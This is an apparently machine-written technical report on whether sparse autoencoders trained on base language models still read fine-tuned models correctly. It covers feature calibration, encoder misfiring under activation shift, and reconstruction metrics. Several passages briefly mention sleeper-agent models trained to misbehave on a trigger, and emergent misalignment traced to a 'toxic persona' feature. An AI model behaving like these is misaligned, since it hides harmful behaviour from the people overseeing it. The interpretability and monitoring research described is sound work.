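# Sparse autoencoder features after fine-tuning: distribution shift, calibration and the interleaving of general data

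## What a sparse autoencoder learns and what fine-tuning changes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers attach to a language model to read its internal state. The model computes a long list of numbers for each word it processes, and the SAE rewrites that list as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of those directions correspond to something a person can name, such as legal terms or sarcasm. Training a good SAE takes a lot of compute, so people often train one on a general-purpose model and keep using it after someone fine-tunes the model for a narrower job. The fine-tuned model computes different numbers, usually on different text, so a direction may no longer correspond to what its label describes.

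### Activations and fine-tuning

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. The value of that sum for one token at one layer is a vector known as the activation. In Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, it has 1,152 entries.

Pretraining sets a model's weights by training it to predict the next token across a very large general corpus. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific dataset. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) describes the supervised form, in which the dataset pairs prompts $x$ with desired responses $y$ and training minimises $-\sum \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the weights $\theta$. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed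 and learns a correction $BA$ to a chosen weight matrix $W$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices, so the model uses $W + BA$. The correction can be as small as a rank-one change to a single matrix. With either method, changing the weights at one layer also changes the activations at later layers, even on the same text.

### The encoder, the decoder and the rule for firing

Take an activation $x$ with $n$ entries and an SAE with $M$ features, where $M$ is much larger than $n$. The SAE computes

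$$\pi(x) = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad f(x) = \sigma(\pi(x)), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

The first two steps are the encoder. The pre-activation $\pi_i(x)$ measures how well $x$ matches the pattern for feature $i$, and the rule $\sigma$ turns most of these values into zeros. A feature fires when $f_i(x)$ is above zero. The decoder then adds up the directions $d_i$ of the firing features, each scaled by its strength, to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training minimises the average of

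$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)),$$

where $S$ penalises codes that use many features and $\lambda$ sets the price.

SAEs differ mainly in $\sigma$. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used ReLU, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero, and penalised the sum of the feature strengths. Since ReLU's cut-off is always zero, the encoder bias acts as a threshold. The penalty pushes all strengths towards zero, including those of features that should fire. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoided this with TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest values for each token, discards the rest and needs no penalty. Under TopK, whether a feature fires depends on the values of all the other features at that token. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann,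 Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK, which applies the limit to a whole batch, so one token may use more features than another.

A third rule, JumpReLU, gives every feature its own threshold $\theta_i$. Values above $\theta_i$ pass through unchanged and values below it become zero. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained such SAEs with the number of firing features as the penalty, and they derived how the expected loss responds to a threshold:

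$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[\, 2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) \;\big|\; \pi_i(x) = \theta_i \big] - \lambda \Big)\, p_i(\theta_i).$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability density of the feature's pre-activations. The first term inside the brackets is the reconstruction accuracy that the SAE would lose by setting the feature to zero when its pre-activation is exactly at the threshold. Training converges where this lost accuracy equals the penalty $\lambda$. The expectation and the density are both taken over the activations used in training, so the derivation justifies the threshold only for those activations.

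The same holds for the other constants. The encoder bias shifts every pre-activation by an amount that suited the training data, and the decoder bias adds the same vector to every reconstruction. The overall scale is also fitted. In *Gemma Scope 2*, Google's open SAE collection for its Gemma 3 models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) divided activations by a fixed scalar so that their mean squared norm was one, then folded that scalar into the SAE's weights after training. A frozen SAE keeps all of these constants when it is applied to the fine-tuned model, where they can make features fire wrongly.

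### The standard measures

Researchers usually judge an SAE by three numbers. L0 is the average number of features that fire per token. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the SAE's error with the error of always predicting the mean activation:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mathbb{E}[x]\|^2}.$$

Some papers instead report explained variance, which is one minus the FVU. The spliced loss measures how much the next-token prediction loss rises when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation and the later layers run on it. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* applies this test to a base model's SAE inside the corresponding chat model.

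L0 can reveal a shift only if the SAE's activation function lets it vary. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the L0 of a JumpReLU SAE trained with added noise fell as low as 122 against a target of 256, while TopK and BatchTopK SAEs held theirs fixed by construction. How good the spliced loss looks depends heavily on the baseline. Some researchers compare it with the loss when the activation is replaced with zeros, and report the share of that damage the SAE avoids. The largest SAE of Gao and colleagues, with 16 million features for GPT-4, scores 98.2% on this measure. Yet with that SAE spliced in, GPT-4 predicts text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute.

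### What it means for a feature to be calibrated

Feature calibration has no agreed definition. In *MetaSAEs* (2026), calibrating a feature means choosing a fixed threshold at which it fires as often as it did under BatchTopK. McDougall and colleagues use the term "sparsity calibration" in connection with training SAEs for chat models. In *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026), which also uses SAEs, calibration means how closely the language model's confidence in its answers matches their accuracy.

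Someone who reads the label "legal terms" next to a feature expects it to fire on legal terms and rarely elsewhere, with a strength that can be compared with earlier readings, and expects its direction to push the model towards legal language. This report calls a feature calibrated to the extent that the following four properties still hold as they did on the data used to train and label the SAE.

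| Check | Quantity, for feature $i$ with labelled concept $c$ |
|---|---|
| Firing rate | $P(f_i > 0)$, the share of tokens on which the feature fires |
| Precision and recall | $P(c \mid f_i > 0)$, the share of firings where the concept is present, and $P(f_i > 0 \mid c)$, the share of the concept's occurrences that the feature catches |
| Activation strength | The distribution of $f_i$ on tokens where the feature fires |
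| Causal effect | The change in the model's output after one adds a multiple of $d_i$ to its activations (steering) |

The firing rate is the easiest to measure, because it needs no judgement about what the text contains, but it is hard to interpret alone. By Bayes' rule, it equals the concept's frequency times recall, divided by precision. A legal feature that works perfectly will still fire more often on court records than on recipes. Precision also depends on the concept's frequency. Suppose a feature fires on 90% of the occurrences of its concept and on 0.1% of other tokens. If the concept makes up 1% of the text, about 90% of firings are correct. If it makes up 0.01%, only about 8% are, even though the feature's error rates on each kind of token are unchanged.

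Even before fine-tuning, many features have low recall for the concept in their label. The usual labelling method is to show a language model the texts on which a feature fires most strongly and ask for a short description, so the model doesn't see the texts that the feature misses. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an explanation covering every "stop" still earned a high score. That feature detects "stop" precisely but misses most cases. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) generated new texts resembling those that activate a feature and found that many interpretable features often failed to fire on them.

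Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, measured how recall changes when the text changes but the model (Gemma 3 27B) and the SAEs stay fixed. The test used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, with the Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic script. Features with labels about content missed the same meaning in Serbian up to four times as often as in reworded English. That ratio is an upper bound, since Karne chose features that already fired on the English originals and on Russian paraphrases. This selection does not bias the comparison between the two Serbian scripts, where the features missed Cyrillic up to 1.35 times as often as Latin, although the sentences were letter-for-letter transliterations.

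Activation strength should be checked separately from firing rate because it can carry meaning. Cunningham and colleagues list a feature that GPT-4 described as responding to the number 5, with moderate to low activation on personal names and some nouns. If fine-tuning doubled the feature's response to names, its firing rate could stay the same, but a strong activation might no longer be good evidence of a 5. Cunningham and colleagues also examined how features affect the output, separately from what activates them. Removing a feature that fires on apostrophes mainly lowered the model's score for a following "s". Fine-tuning could change that effect without changing the firing pattern, because the effect depends on the later layers.

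### Why good reconstruction does not settle the matter

The FVU is computed only from $x$ and $\hat{x}$ at the SAE's layer. It does not use the concept in a feature's label, so it cannot measure precision or recall, and it does not include later layers, so it cannot measure the effect of steering. Firing rates and strengths affect it only through the sum that forms $\hat{x}$, and different combinations of features can add up to nearly the same vector. Gao and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per token could reconstruct everything perfectly and have no structure. The spliced loss includes the effect on later layers, but it also measures all the features together.

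The average also hides rare features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) notes that very frequent features dominate the reconstruction loss. A feature that fires on one token in a million can fail completely without visibly changing the FVU, and the features that interest an auditor may well be rare.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether SAEs that reconstruct activations well also recover the true features. It first uses artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions with realistic, very unequal frequencies. Four kinds of SAE reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, nearly all from the most frequent, while TopK recovered 43%. The paper also reports SAEs trained on real language-model activations with key parts fixed at, or held close to, random values. These came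 close to fully trained SAEs in explained variance (0.79 against 0.85) and automated interpretability scores (0.87 against 0.90). None of these experiments involved fine-tuning, but they show that an SAE can have a reasonable FVU and a poor dictionary, so a reasonable FVU doesn't establish that individual features are correct.

A higher FVU also doesn't necessarily mean that the old features have stopped working. Fine-tuning may add a component to the activations that the old dictionary has no direction for, which raises the FVU even if every old feature still fires where it should. Similarity between the raw activations is no more reliable a guide. Chopra found that activations can keep almost the same direction through fine-tuning while the feature activations diverge.

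### Separating new data from a new model

Someone who applies an old SAE to a fine-tuned model has usually changed two things at once. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, separated them in work at Anthropic on sleeper agents, models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. Their four stages form a two-by-two table:

| | Old model | New model |
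|---|---|---|
| **Old data** | Reference: the conditions under which the SAE was trained | Model shift alone |
| **New data** | Data shift alone | Both shifts together |

Bricken and colleagues updated the SAE at each stage, but the table applies equally well to a frozen one. Cells in the same column use the same model on different text, as in Karne's experiment with Serbian. Cells in the same row use the same text on both models, and only this comparison shows feature drift in the strict sense. The top-left and bottom-right cells differ in both text and model, so comparing them directly cannot show which change affected a feature.

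With chat models, the row comparison requires feeding both models the same fixed set of transcripts. If each model writes its own answers, the texts differ too, and a change in feature firing mixes the shift in the text with the shift in the model.

### An example from OpenAI

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used an SAE to study why a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They trained the SAE on activations from the middle-layer residual stream of the GPT-4o base model, collected while the model read about 136 billion tokens of documents from the pretraining distribution. The SAE had 2.1 million features and used TopK with $k = 64$. They then reused it on chat conversations in post-trained versions of the model.

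The comparison involves three models: the base model, the post-trained GPT-4o, and the copies of GPT-4o that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned further. For each feature, they averaged the activation over the evaluation conversations before and after this further fine-tuning and took the difference. Both averages belong in the bottom-right cell of the table, because the data and the model both differ from those used to train the SAE. The difference isolates the effect of the further fine-tuning, but it does not establish that a feature meant the same thing in the chat model as in the base model. L0 could not have revealed a change in meaning either, because TopK holds it at 64 on any text.

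The method partly covers the four checks. Average activation combines how often a feature fires with how strongly, so a rise may come from either. The researchers tested causal effect directly by steering, and identified a "toxic persona" feature that controls the misbehaviour. They interpreted the chosen features from the web text and chat log examples that activated them most strongly, which gives some evidence about precision at high strengths but little about recall.

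Wang and colleagues expected the representations to remain substantially similar because their fine-tuning was brief, and they suggested that longer training might call for crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained jointly on two models. That reasoning applies to the final fine-tuning step, but the step from base model to chat model is much longer, and other groups have updated the SAE for it. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes an SAE that also began on GPT-4o's base model, with the same $k = 64$, and was then trained further on chat activations from ChatGPT-4o. McDougall and colleagues did the same for every instruction-tuned Gemma 3 model, training the pretraining SAE further on conversations in which the model had written the replies.

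## How shifted activations make a fixed encoder misfire

A frozen encoder is a fixed linear map followed by a fixed firing rule, so one can work out exactly how it responds when its input changes. Let $w_i$ be feature $i$'s row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_i$ its entry in $b_{\text{enc}}$. Suppose that new text or fine-tuning replaces an activation $x$ with $x + \delta$. Then

$$\pi_i(x+\delta) = w_i \cdot (x + \delta) + b_i = \pi_i(x) + w_i \cdot \delta .$$

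A feature's pre-activation shifts by the dot product of its encoder row with the change in the activation, while its bias and threshold stay fixed. A small change along the row can therefore affect the feature more than a large change perpendicular to it. In a space of 1,152 dimensions, as in Gemma 3 1B, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.03 with any given row, but the best-aligned of 16,000 random rows would reach about 0.12. A change unrelated to any concept will thus barely move most features but move a few several times as far.

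The same arithmetic helps explain Chopra's finding that activations can keep almost the same direction while feature activations diverge. If an activation is the sum of 64 perpendicular contributions of equal length, removing one of them still leaves a cosine similarity of 0.992 between the old and new activations.

### Four kinds of change

| Change | New activation | New pre-activation of feature $i$ |
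|---|---|---|
| Constant offset $c$ | $x + c$ | $\pi_i(x) + w_i \cdot c$ |
| Change of norm by a factor $\alpha$ | $\alpha x$ | $\alpha\, w_i \cdot x + b_i$ |
| Rotation $R$ | $Rx$ | $(R^{\top} w_i) \cdot x + b_i$ |
| New direction $u$, with a strength $a(x)$ that varies by token | $x + a(x)\,u$ | $\pi_i(x) + a(x)\, w_i \cdot u$ |

Fine-tuning can produce all four at once, but they cause different errors.

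**Constant offset.** Under JumpReLU, adding a constant offset $c$ to the activations has the same effect on whether feature $i$ fires as lowering its threshold by $w_i \cdot c$. Features whose encoder rows have a positive dot product with $c$ start to fire on tokens where they used to fall just short of the threshold, and those with a negative dot product stop firing on tokens where they used to just exceed it. Under TopK, the cut-off at each token is the $k$-th largest pre-activation, so an offset that raised every feature equally would leave the selection unchanged. Feature $j$ overtakes feature $i$ only when $w_j \cdot c - w_i \cdot c$ is larger than the lead $\pi_i(x) - \pi_j(x)$. Because $k$ is fixed, every feature that is wrongly selected displaces another.

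Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) examined an extreme form of this problem in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*. They split each pre-activation into a constant part, $w_i \cdot \mu$, where $\mu$ is the mean activation, and a part that varies with the input. The biases are zero at the start of SAE training, so nothing cancels the constant part. In their toy example, one dimension of the activation is always near 1,000 and the others vary with a standard deviation of 1. A feature with a weight of +0.01 on the large dimension has about 10 added to its pre-activation and fires on every input, while a feature with a weight of −0.01 never fires. TopK therefore selects the same features every time, and with 8,192 features and $k = 64$, up to 99.2% of the dictionary is unused.

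Training repairs this only as the SAE's bias slowly adjusts to cancel the mean. When Simon and colleagues froze the bias in synthetic runs, features with permanently negative pre-activations did not recover. An SAE reused after fine-tuning also has a frozen bias, but that bias already cancels the old mean, so only the change in the mean matters. That change may be modest, although narrow fine-tuning can leave an offset on unrelated text. The worst cases in the study were protein and vision models. For every language model they tried, Simon and colleagues could train an SAE with no dead features.

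A trained SAE can depend heavily on a component that all activations share. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, applied SAEs for Gemma 2 2B to a steering vector, the average difference between activations on paired prompts. The subtraction had removed the shared component. The encoder row for feature 4888 points strongly against this component, and the SAE had learned an encoder bias of 86.20 to compensate. The feature fired at 95.04 on the steering vector and at 89.06 on a vector of zeros, so its activation on the steering vector came almost entirely from its bias.

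If fine-tuning rescales an activation $x$ by a factor $\alpha$, a JumpReLU feature fires when $w_i \cdot x > (\theta_i - b_i)/\alpha$. When the threshold $\theta_i$ is above the bias $b_i$, a larger norm makes the feature fire more easily. When the bias is above the threshold, a smaller norm does, because the pre-activation approaches $b_i$, and at a small enough norm the feature fires on any input. Under TopK with equal biases, rescaling preserves the ranking of features and changes only their strengths. With unequal biases, a larger norm makes the ranking depend more on how well each feature matches $x$ and less on its bias.

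Steering vectors are much shorter than ordinary activations, and Mayne and colleagues found that their steering vector and the zero vector shared four of their five strongest features. Rescaling the steering vector to a normal length did not solve the problem, because it does not restore the component that ordinary activations have in common. Scaling an activation $x$ by $\alpha$ changes it by $(\alpha - 1)x$. For a given $\alpha$, the size of this change is proportional to the length of $x$, so tokens with unusually large norms move furthest.

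**Rotation.** Rotating the activations affects a frozen encoder's output in the same way as rotating its rows in the opposite direction. The old rows then point the wrong way, but a newly trained SAE could do as well as the old one did, because rotation preserves all lengths and angles. If a concept's direction was aligned with its feature's row and turns away by an angle $\varphi$, its contribution to the pre-activation is multiplied by $\cos\varphi$. A JumpReLU feature then stops firing on its weaker cases first. If the concept's direction turns towards another feature's row, that feature may start to fire as well, and under TopK it can replace the first. Replacement takes the least rotation where the dictionary has several features close together, such as those for related legal terms, and a reader would then see a plausible but wrong label.

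A new component in the activation can change the values of old features even if the dictionary has no entry for its direction. The encoder has far more rows than the activation has dimensions, and in practice the rows span the space, so no direction is perpendicular to all of them. When the new component is weak, JumpReLU features stay below their thresholds and the component ends up in the reconstruction error. When it is strong, features partly aligned with it fire even though their concepts are absent. Under TopK, these features move up the ranking and displace genuine features, starting with those that had only just been selected.

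A change in activations can also point against a direction in the dictionary. The steering vector of Mayne and colleagues had a negative component along feature 14004. The SAE can't represent negative strengths, so that feature's activation was zero. The vector also activated feature 3517, which has a cosine similarity of −0.82 with feature 14004 and rarely fired on either set of prompts. In an ordinary activation, fine-tuning should cause this error only if it subtracts more of a concept than was present, because a smaller subtraction only weakens the concept.

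### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 3 and that its concept is present in 1% of tokens. Its pre-activations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 5 on those tokens and 0 on the rest. A constant offset moves both distributions by the same amount.

| Shift in pre-activation | Firing where the concept is absent | Recall | Precision |
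|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.023% | 93.3% | 98% |
| 0 | 0.135% | 97.7% | 88% |
| +0.5 | 0.62% | 99.4% | 62% |
| +1 | 2.28% | 99.9% | 31% |

An upward shift of half a standard deviation increases false firings more than fourfold. Recall improves, so someone who checked only known examples of the concept would conclude that the feature was working better. Precision falls because the concept is rare. For a concept present in only 0.1% of tokens, the same shift would lower precision from 42% to 14%.

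Rotation mainly lowers recall. If the concept's direction turns by 45 degrees and the background stays the same, the centre of the second distribution falls from 5 to about 3.5. Recall then drops from 98% to 70%, and precision from 88% to 84%.

Shifts that average to zero across features can still increase the total number of false firings. If half of 16,000 such features shift up by 0.5 and half shift down by 0.5 at a token where all their concepts are absent, the number of false firings rises from about 22 to about 52, because the features that shift up gain far more firings than the others lose. An SAE without a fixed number of active features may therefore activate more features on unfamiliar input, even if the change favours no particular feature.

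### The amortisation problem

So far, the dictionary and the encoder have counted as one object, but they can fail separately. Given a dictionary, one could ignore the encoder and look for the best sparse code for each activation by solving

$$f^{*} = \arg\min_{f}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\Big\| x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_i f_i\, d_i \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i| .$$

A standard algorithm for this, FISTA, repeats two steps: it adjusts the code to reduce the error, then shrinks every coefficient towards zero and removes the small ones. It may need hundreds of rounds per activation. An SAE replaces this search with one pass through a learned encoder. This is called amortised inference because the work of solving the problem is done once, during training. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines an SAE this way and calls the resulting loss of accuracy the amortisation gap.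 *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that an SAE whose encoder is a linear map followed by a nonlinearity cannot fully close the gap when two or more sources can be active at once.

The encoder misfires because feature directions overlap. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are not perpendicular, an activation that contains the second concept also has a component along $d_1$. FISTA can correct for this, because once $d_2$ accounts for part of the activation, less evidence remains for $d_1$. A one-pass encoder scores all the features at once, so it can't make this correction. Its row for feature 1 can be perpendicular to some of the other directions, which removes their interference, but not to all of them, because there are more directions than dimensions. Training favours removing interference between concepts that often occur together in the data.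 When concept 1 later appears with a concept it didn't appear with in training, the other concept's contribution acts as a $\delta$ that the encoder wasn't trained to cancel.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested this with artificial data in which they knew the true concepts. Each example had at most $k$ active concepts, and a fixed matrix compressed them into a vector with fewer dimensions. During training, the concepts active alongside concept 1 came from one half of the remaining concepts, and in the test they came from the other half. An encoder could therefore do well in training by responding to the concepts that usually accompanied concept 1, then fail in the test when they no longer did.

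When FISTA used the true dictionary, a classifier trained on its codes could tell whether concept 1 was strongly active with an accuracy of about 0.97 on the unseen combinations, at every size from 50 to 10,000 concepts. SAEs did much worse, and more data did not help. Using 100 concepts, Barin-Pacela and colleagues increased the training set from 100 to 100,000 examples and measured the correlation (1 is perfect) between recovered and true concepts on familiar combinations. ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45, and the JumpReLU SAE fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1. A classical method that alternates between FISTA and updates to the dictionary reached 0.98 with only 1,000 examples.

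Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried the repair these results suggest, keeping a frozen SAE's dictionary and replacing its encoder with FISTA, but found little improvement. For most SAE types, the correlation stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4 whether the encoder or FISTA computed the codes, because the dictionary's directions were wrong. TopK was an exception when there were only 100 concepts. Its directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA on that dictionary reached a correlation of 0.87 on new combinations. This advantage disappeared with 5,000 concepts, where the TopK SAE activated about the right number of features but only 3% of them were correct. The classical method also failed to learn a good dictionary at that size. Barin-Pacela and colleagues therefore blame dictionary learning more than the encoder, although the encoder fails too.

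The experiment covers only data shift, because the matrix that turns concepts into activations stayed fixed. Fine-tuning can also change that matrix, and then even a perfect search through the old dictionary would use the wrong directions.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also applied the classical method to real language models and trained classifiers on the resulting codes for eight text-classification datasets. On Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 features, the method's codes averaged 95.8% accuracy, against 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for the raw activations. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, the three scores were within 0.2 points of one another. The result shows that inference by search is practical with a dictionary of realistic size. It is weak evidence about shifted inputs, because the test texts came from the same distribution as the training texts and no public benchmark withholds known combinations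 of concepts in natural language. The classical method also learned its own dictionary, so differences in accuracy cannot be attributed to the encoder alone.

### Evidence from changed text alone

Experiments on data shift give a first indication of how badly real encoders misfire. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, wanted text that was certain to be unfamiliar to the model. This is hard to arrange for a model trained on the internet, so they trained a 25-million-parameter GPT-2 model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 and essentially free of typos. The model read one character at a time, so a typo could not change how the text was split into tokens. They then trained SAEs on its activations, using ReLU rather than TopK so that the number of active features could vary.

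When every word contained a typo, nearly 30% more distinct features fired over the course of a text at layer 6 than on the clean version. The number rose almost in proportion to the share of misspelled words. Suresh and colleagues also combined reconstruction error and feature activity in one score,

$$F(x) = \frac{\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{s} + \sum_i f_i(x) \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i},$$

where $s$ is the median error on the SAE's training data and $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ fired there. The second term is large when normally rare features fire strongly. The mean score rose from 527.9 on clean text to 568.7 when half the words had typos. Modern poetry scored 558.0 and Shakespeare 600.4. For Llama 3.1 8B, with an existing SAE trained on chat data, the score on the same kind of stories rose from 771.8 to 858.9 when 80% of the words had typos. Typos are less foreign to that model, and the scores for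 clean and corrupted text overlapped more than in the small one.

Suresh and colleagues call the extra features spurious, but their counts do not show this. Shakespeare contains ideas that children's stories lack, and a feature that fires on one of those ideas may be correct. Typos are better evidence because they leave the story unchanged, although a model might reasonably represent a misspelled word as a new string of characters. Settling this would require checking each feature's label against the text.

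Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) ran such a check on images in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained TopK SAEs on several layers of an image classifier, had GPT-5.5 label the features, and asked it whether the labels of the most active features fitted each test image. The labels fitted less often on shifted images than on familiar ones, and the gap was larger in later layers. GPT-5.5 was told to reject a label only if it clearly did not apply, so the test was lenient towards the features. Some of the shifted images showed familiar objects with added corruption such as noise, where new content can't explain a wrong label. TopK SAEs fix the number of active features, so counting them could not have revealed this misfiring.

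Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, measured the practical harm for language models. They trained two kinds of probe, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from the model's internal state. Both were logistic regressions, one on the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B and the other on selected features of a JumpReLU SAE. They trained both on ordinary data and tested them on eight shifted datasets. Two were harder versions of standard tests of grammar and logical inference, three were translations into other languages, and three altered the names of historical figures or replaced them with cartoon characters.

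The SAE probes often generalised worse than the raw probes. Both kinds of probe started from the same activations, so where the raw probe succeeded, the activations contained the information and the SAE's features did not preserve it in usable form. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes were also slightly worse on average under ordinary conditions, so part of the deficit is not due to the shift.

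They then tested one possible cause, that the probes relied on irrelevant features that happened to correlate with the answer in training. A language model ranked eight features per task by how relevant their labels were, and the researchers removed the least relevant. This improved the AUC (the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but did not help on a third. The gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift.

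Alternatively, the relevant features themselves may have stopped working. The best feature for detecting the phrase "living room" was labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms and had an AUC of 0.99 on English text. On French translations its AUC was 0.64, where 0.5 is chance, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. A feature labelled as detecting laboratory equipment did just as well on the French text, with an AUC of 0.65.

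Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute failures of this kind to SAE inference that does not generalise. A simpler explanation for the "living room" feature is that it may have only ever detected the English phrase, and its label was too broad. In that case the encoder worked as trained, and the mistake was expecting the feature to work in French. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing whether the feature's decoder direction is present in the French activations. If it is, the encoder missed it, and a better inference method could recover it using the old dictionary. If it isn't, the model represents the French phrase differently, and no change to the encoder would make the label correct.

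## How well old autoencoders reconstruct fine-tuned models

Researchers who study a chat model often use an SAE that someone else trained on the base model, because open collections offer few alternatives. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven Qwen models, and its SAEs for six of them were trained on the base version. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) applies Google's base-model SAEs unchanged to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, citing earlier reconstruction tests as justification. Such tests are popular because they need no labels. Researchers run the old SAE on the new model and measure the FVU and the spliced loss.

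### From base models to chat models

In 2024 Kissane and colleagues trained an SAE on the middle-layer residual stream of each model in three pairs of base and chat models, then ran it on the other model in the pair. Both models read the same general text, without chat formatting, so the main comparison measures only the effect of changing the model. The SAEs transferred on Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. Splicing the base SAE into Mistral's chat model gave almost the same loss as splicing in the SAE trained on that chat model, although the base SAE used more features per token. The SAEs did not transfer on Gemma 1 2B, and the researchers pointed to the unusually large difference between its base and chat weights.

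The scale used for spliced loss makes reconstruction errors look small here, as it did for GPT-4. Replacing the activation with zeros raised the loss of Mistral's chat model from 1.70 to 10.37, so an SAE that avoids 98% of that increase still adds 0.17 to the loss.

Kissane and colleagues also excluded activations with unusually large norms, because the SAEs failed badly on these when they came from the model the SAEs weren't trained on. For Mistral, the cutoff was about three times the average norm. This removed 0.22% of the tokens in Mistral's chat model, nearly all of them newlines or the marker that opens a text. Fine-tuning can change which tokens are outliers. In the Qwen base model, every outlier was the opening marker. In the chat model, outliers were more than three times as common, and 71% were other tokens among the first ten positions. Outliers are few, but reconstructing one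 badly damages the predictions at many later tokens. A short round of further SAE training on chat activations made the filter unnecessary.

When Kissane and colleagues switched the test data to about 50 instructions and the replies of Mistral's chat model, both SAEs reconstructed activations less accurately, including the one trained on the chat model. That SAE's training data was general text, so the test data was different even though the model was the same.

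In their main test for *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) compared the base model's SAEs with SAEs trained on the chat model, using 1,024 replies generated by the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The base SAEs nearly matched the chat SAEs on spliced loss but were further behind on FVU. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly reweights old features and adds some chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next token. Missing those new features would raise the base SAEs' FVU but barely change their spliced loss. They did not test this, but if they are right, spliced loss is a poor guide to what the chat model has newly learned.

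Rescaling the chat model's activations to match the norm of the SAEs' training activations made the trade-off between L0 and FVU very slightly worse, so a uniform change of norm does not explain the gap. The comparison SAEs were not ideal, because they were trained on pretraining documents wrapped in chat markers and not on real conversations.

Splicing a base SAE into the chat model sometimes lowered the model's loss on users' prompts. Lieberum and colleagues explain that post-training rewards the model for good replies and doesn't train it to predict what users will type. A lower loss on prompt tokens therefore doesn't show that the SAE's reconstruction is faithful.

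*Llama Scope* (2024) reports a similar transfer for Llama 3.1 8B, using real chat histories and SAEs from every layer. Neither L0 nor the spliced loss worsened significantly except at the last layer. One middle-layer SAE added 0.162 to the base model's loss but only 0.090 to the chat model's. *Llama Scope* does not conclude that the SAE suits the chat model better, because errors may raise the loss less on chat text.

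*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) also found poor reconstruction at the last layer. It applied an SAE trained on the base model to the final block of the chat version of Qwen3-1.7B, and the SAE explained half of the variance in the activations studied. Without the same figure for the base model, we can't tell how much of the unexplained variance is due to fine-tuning, but a result from a middle layer should not be generalized to the whole network.

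### Models tuned for one task

Chat tuning is broad, whereas *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a project report posted on a forum, tested two models fully fine-tuned for a single task each: a Mistral-7B for mathematics and a Gemma 1 2B for Python. Each model and its base were run on text from the SAE's own training data. Outlier tokens were removed, as Kissane and colleagues had done, before the loss and the variance explained were computed.

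| Base SAE applied to | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B, mathematics | Gemma 1 2B | Gemma 1 2B, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine similarity with base activations | 1 | 0.965 | 1 | 0.669 |
| Variance explained | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.97 | −10.27 |
| Loss added by splicing | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 4.21 |
| L0 | 83 | 90 | 54 | 85 |
| Features that never fired | 0.76% | 0.64% | 48.1% | 0.1% |

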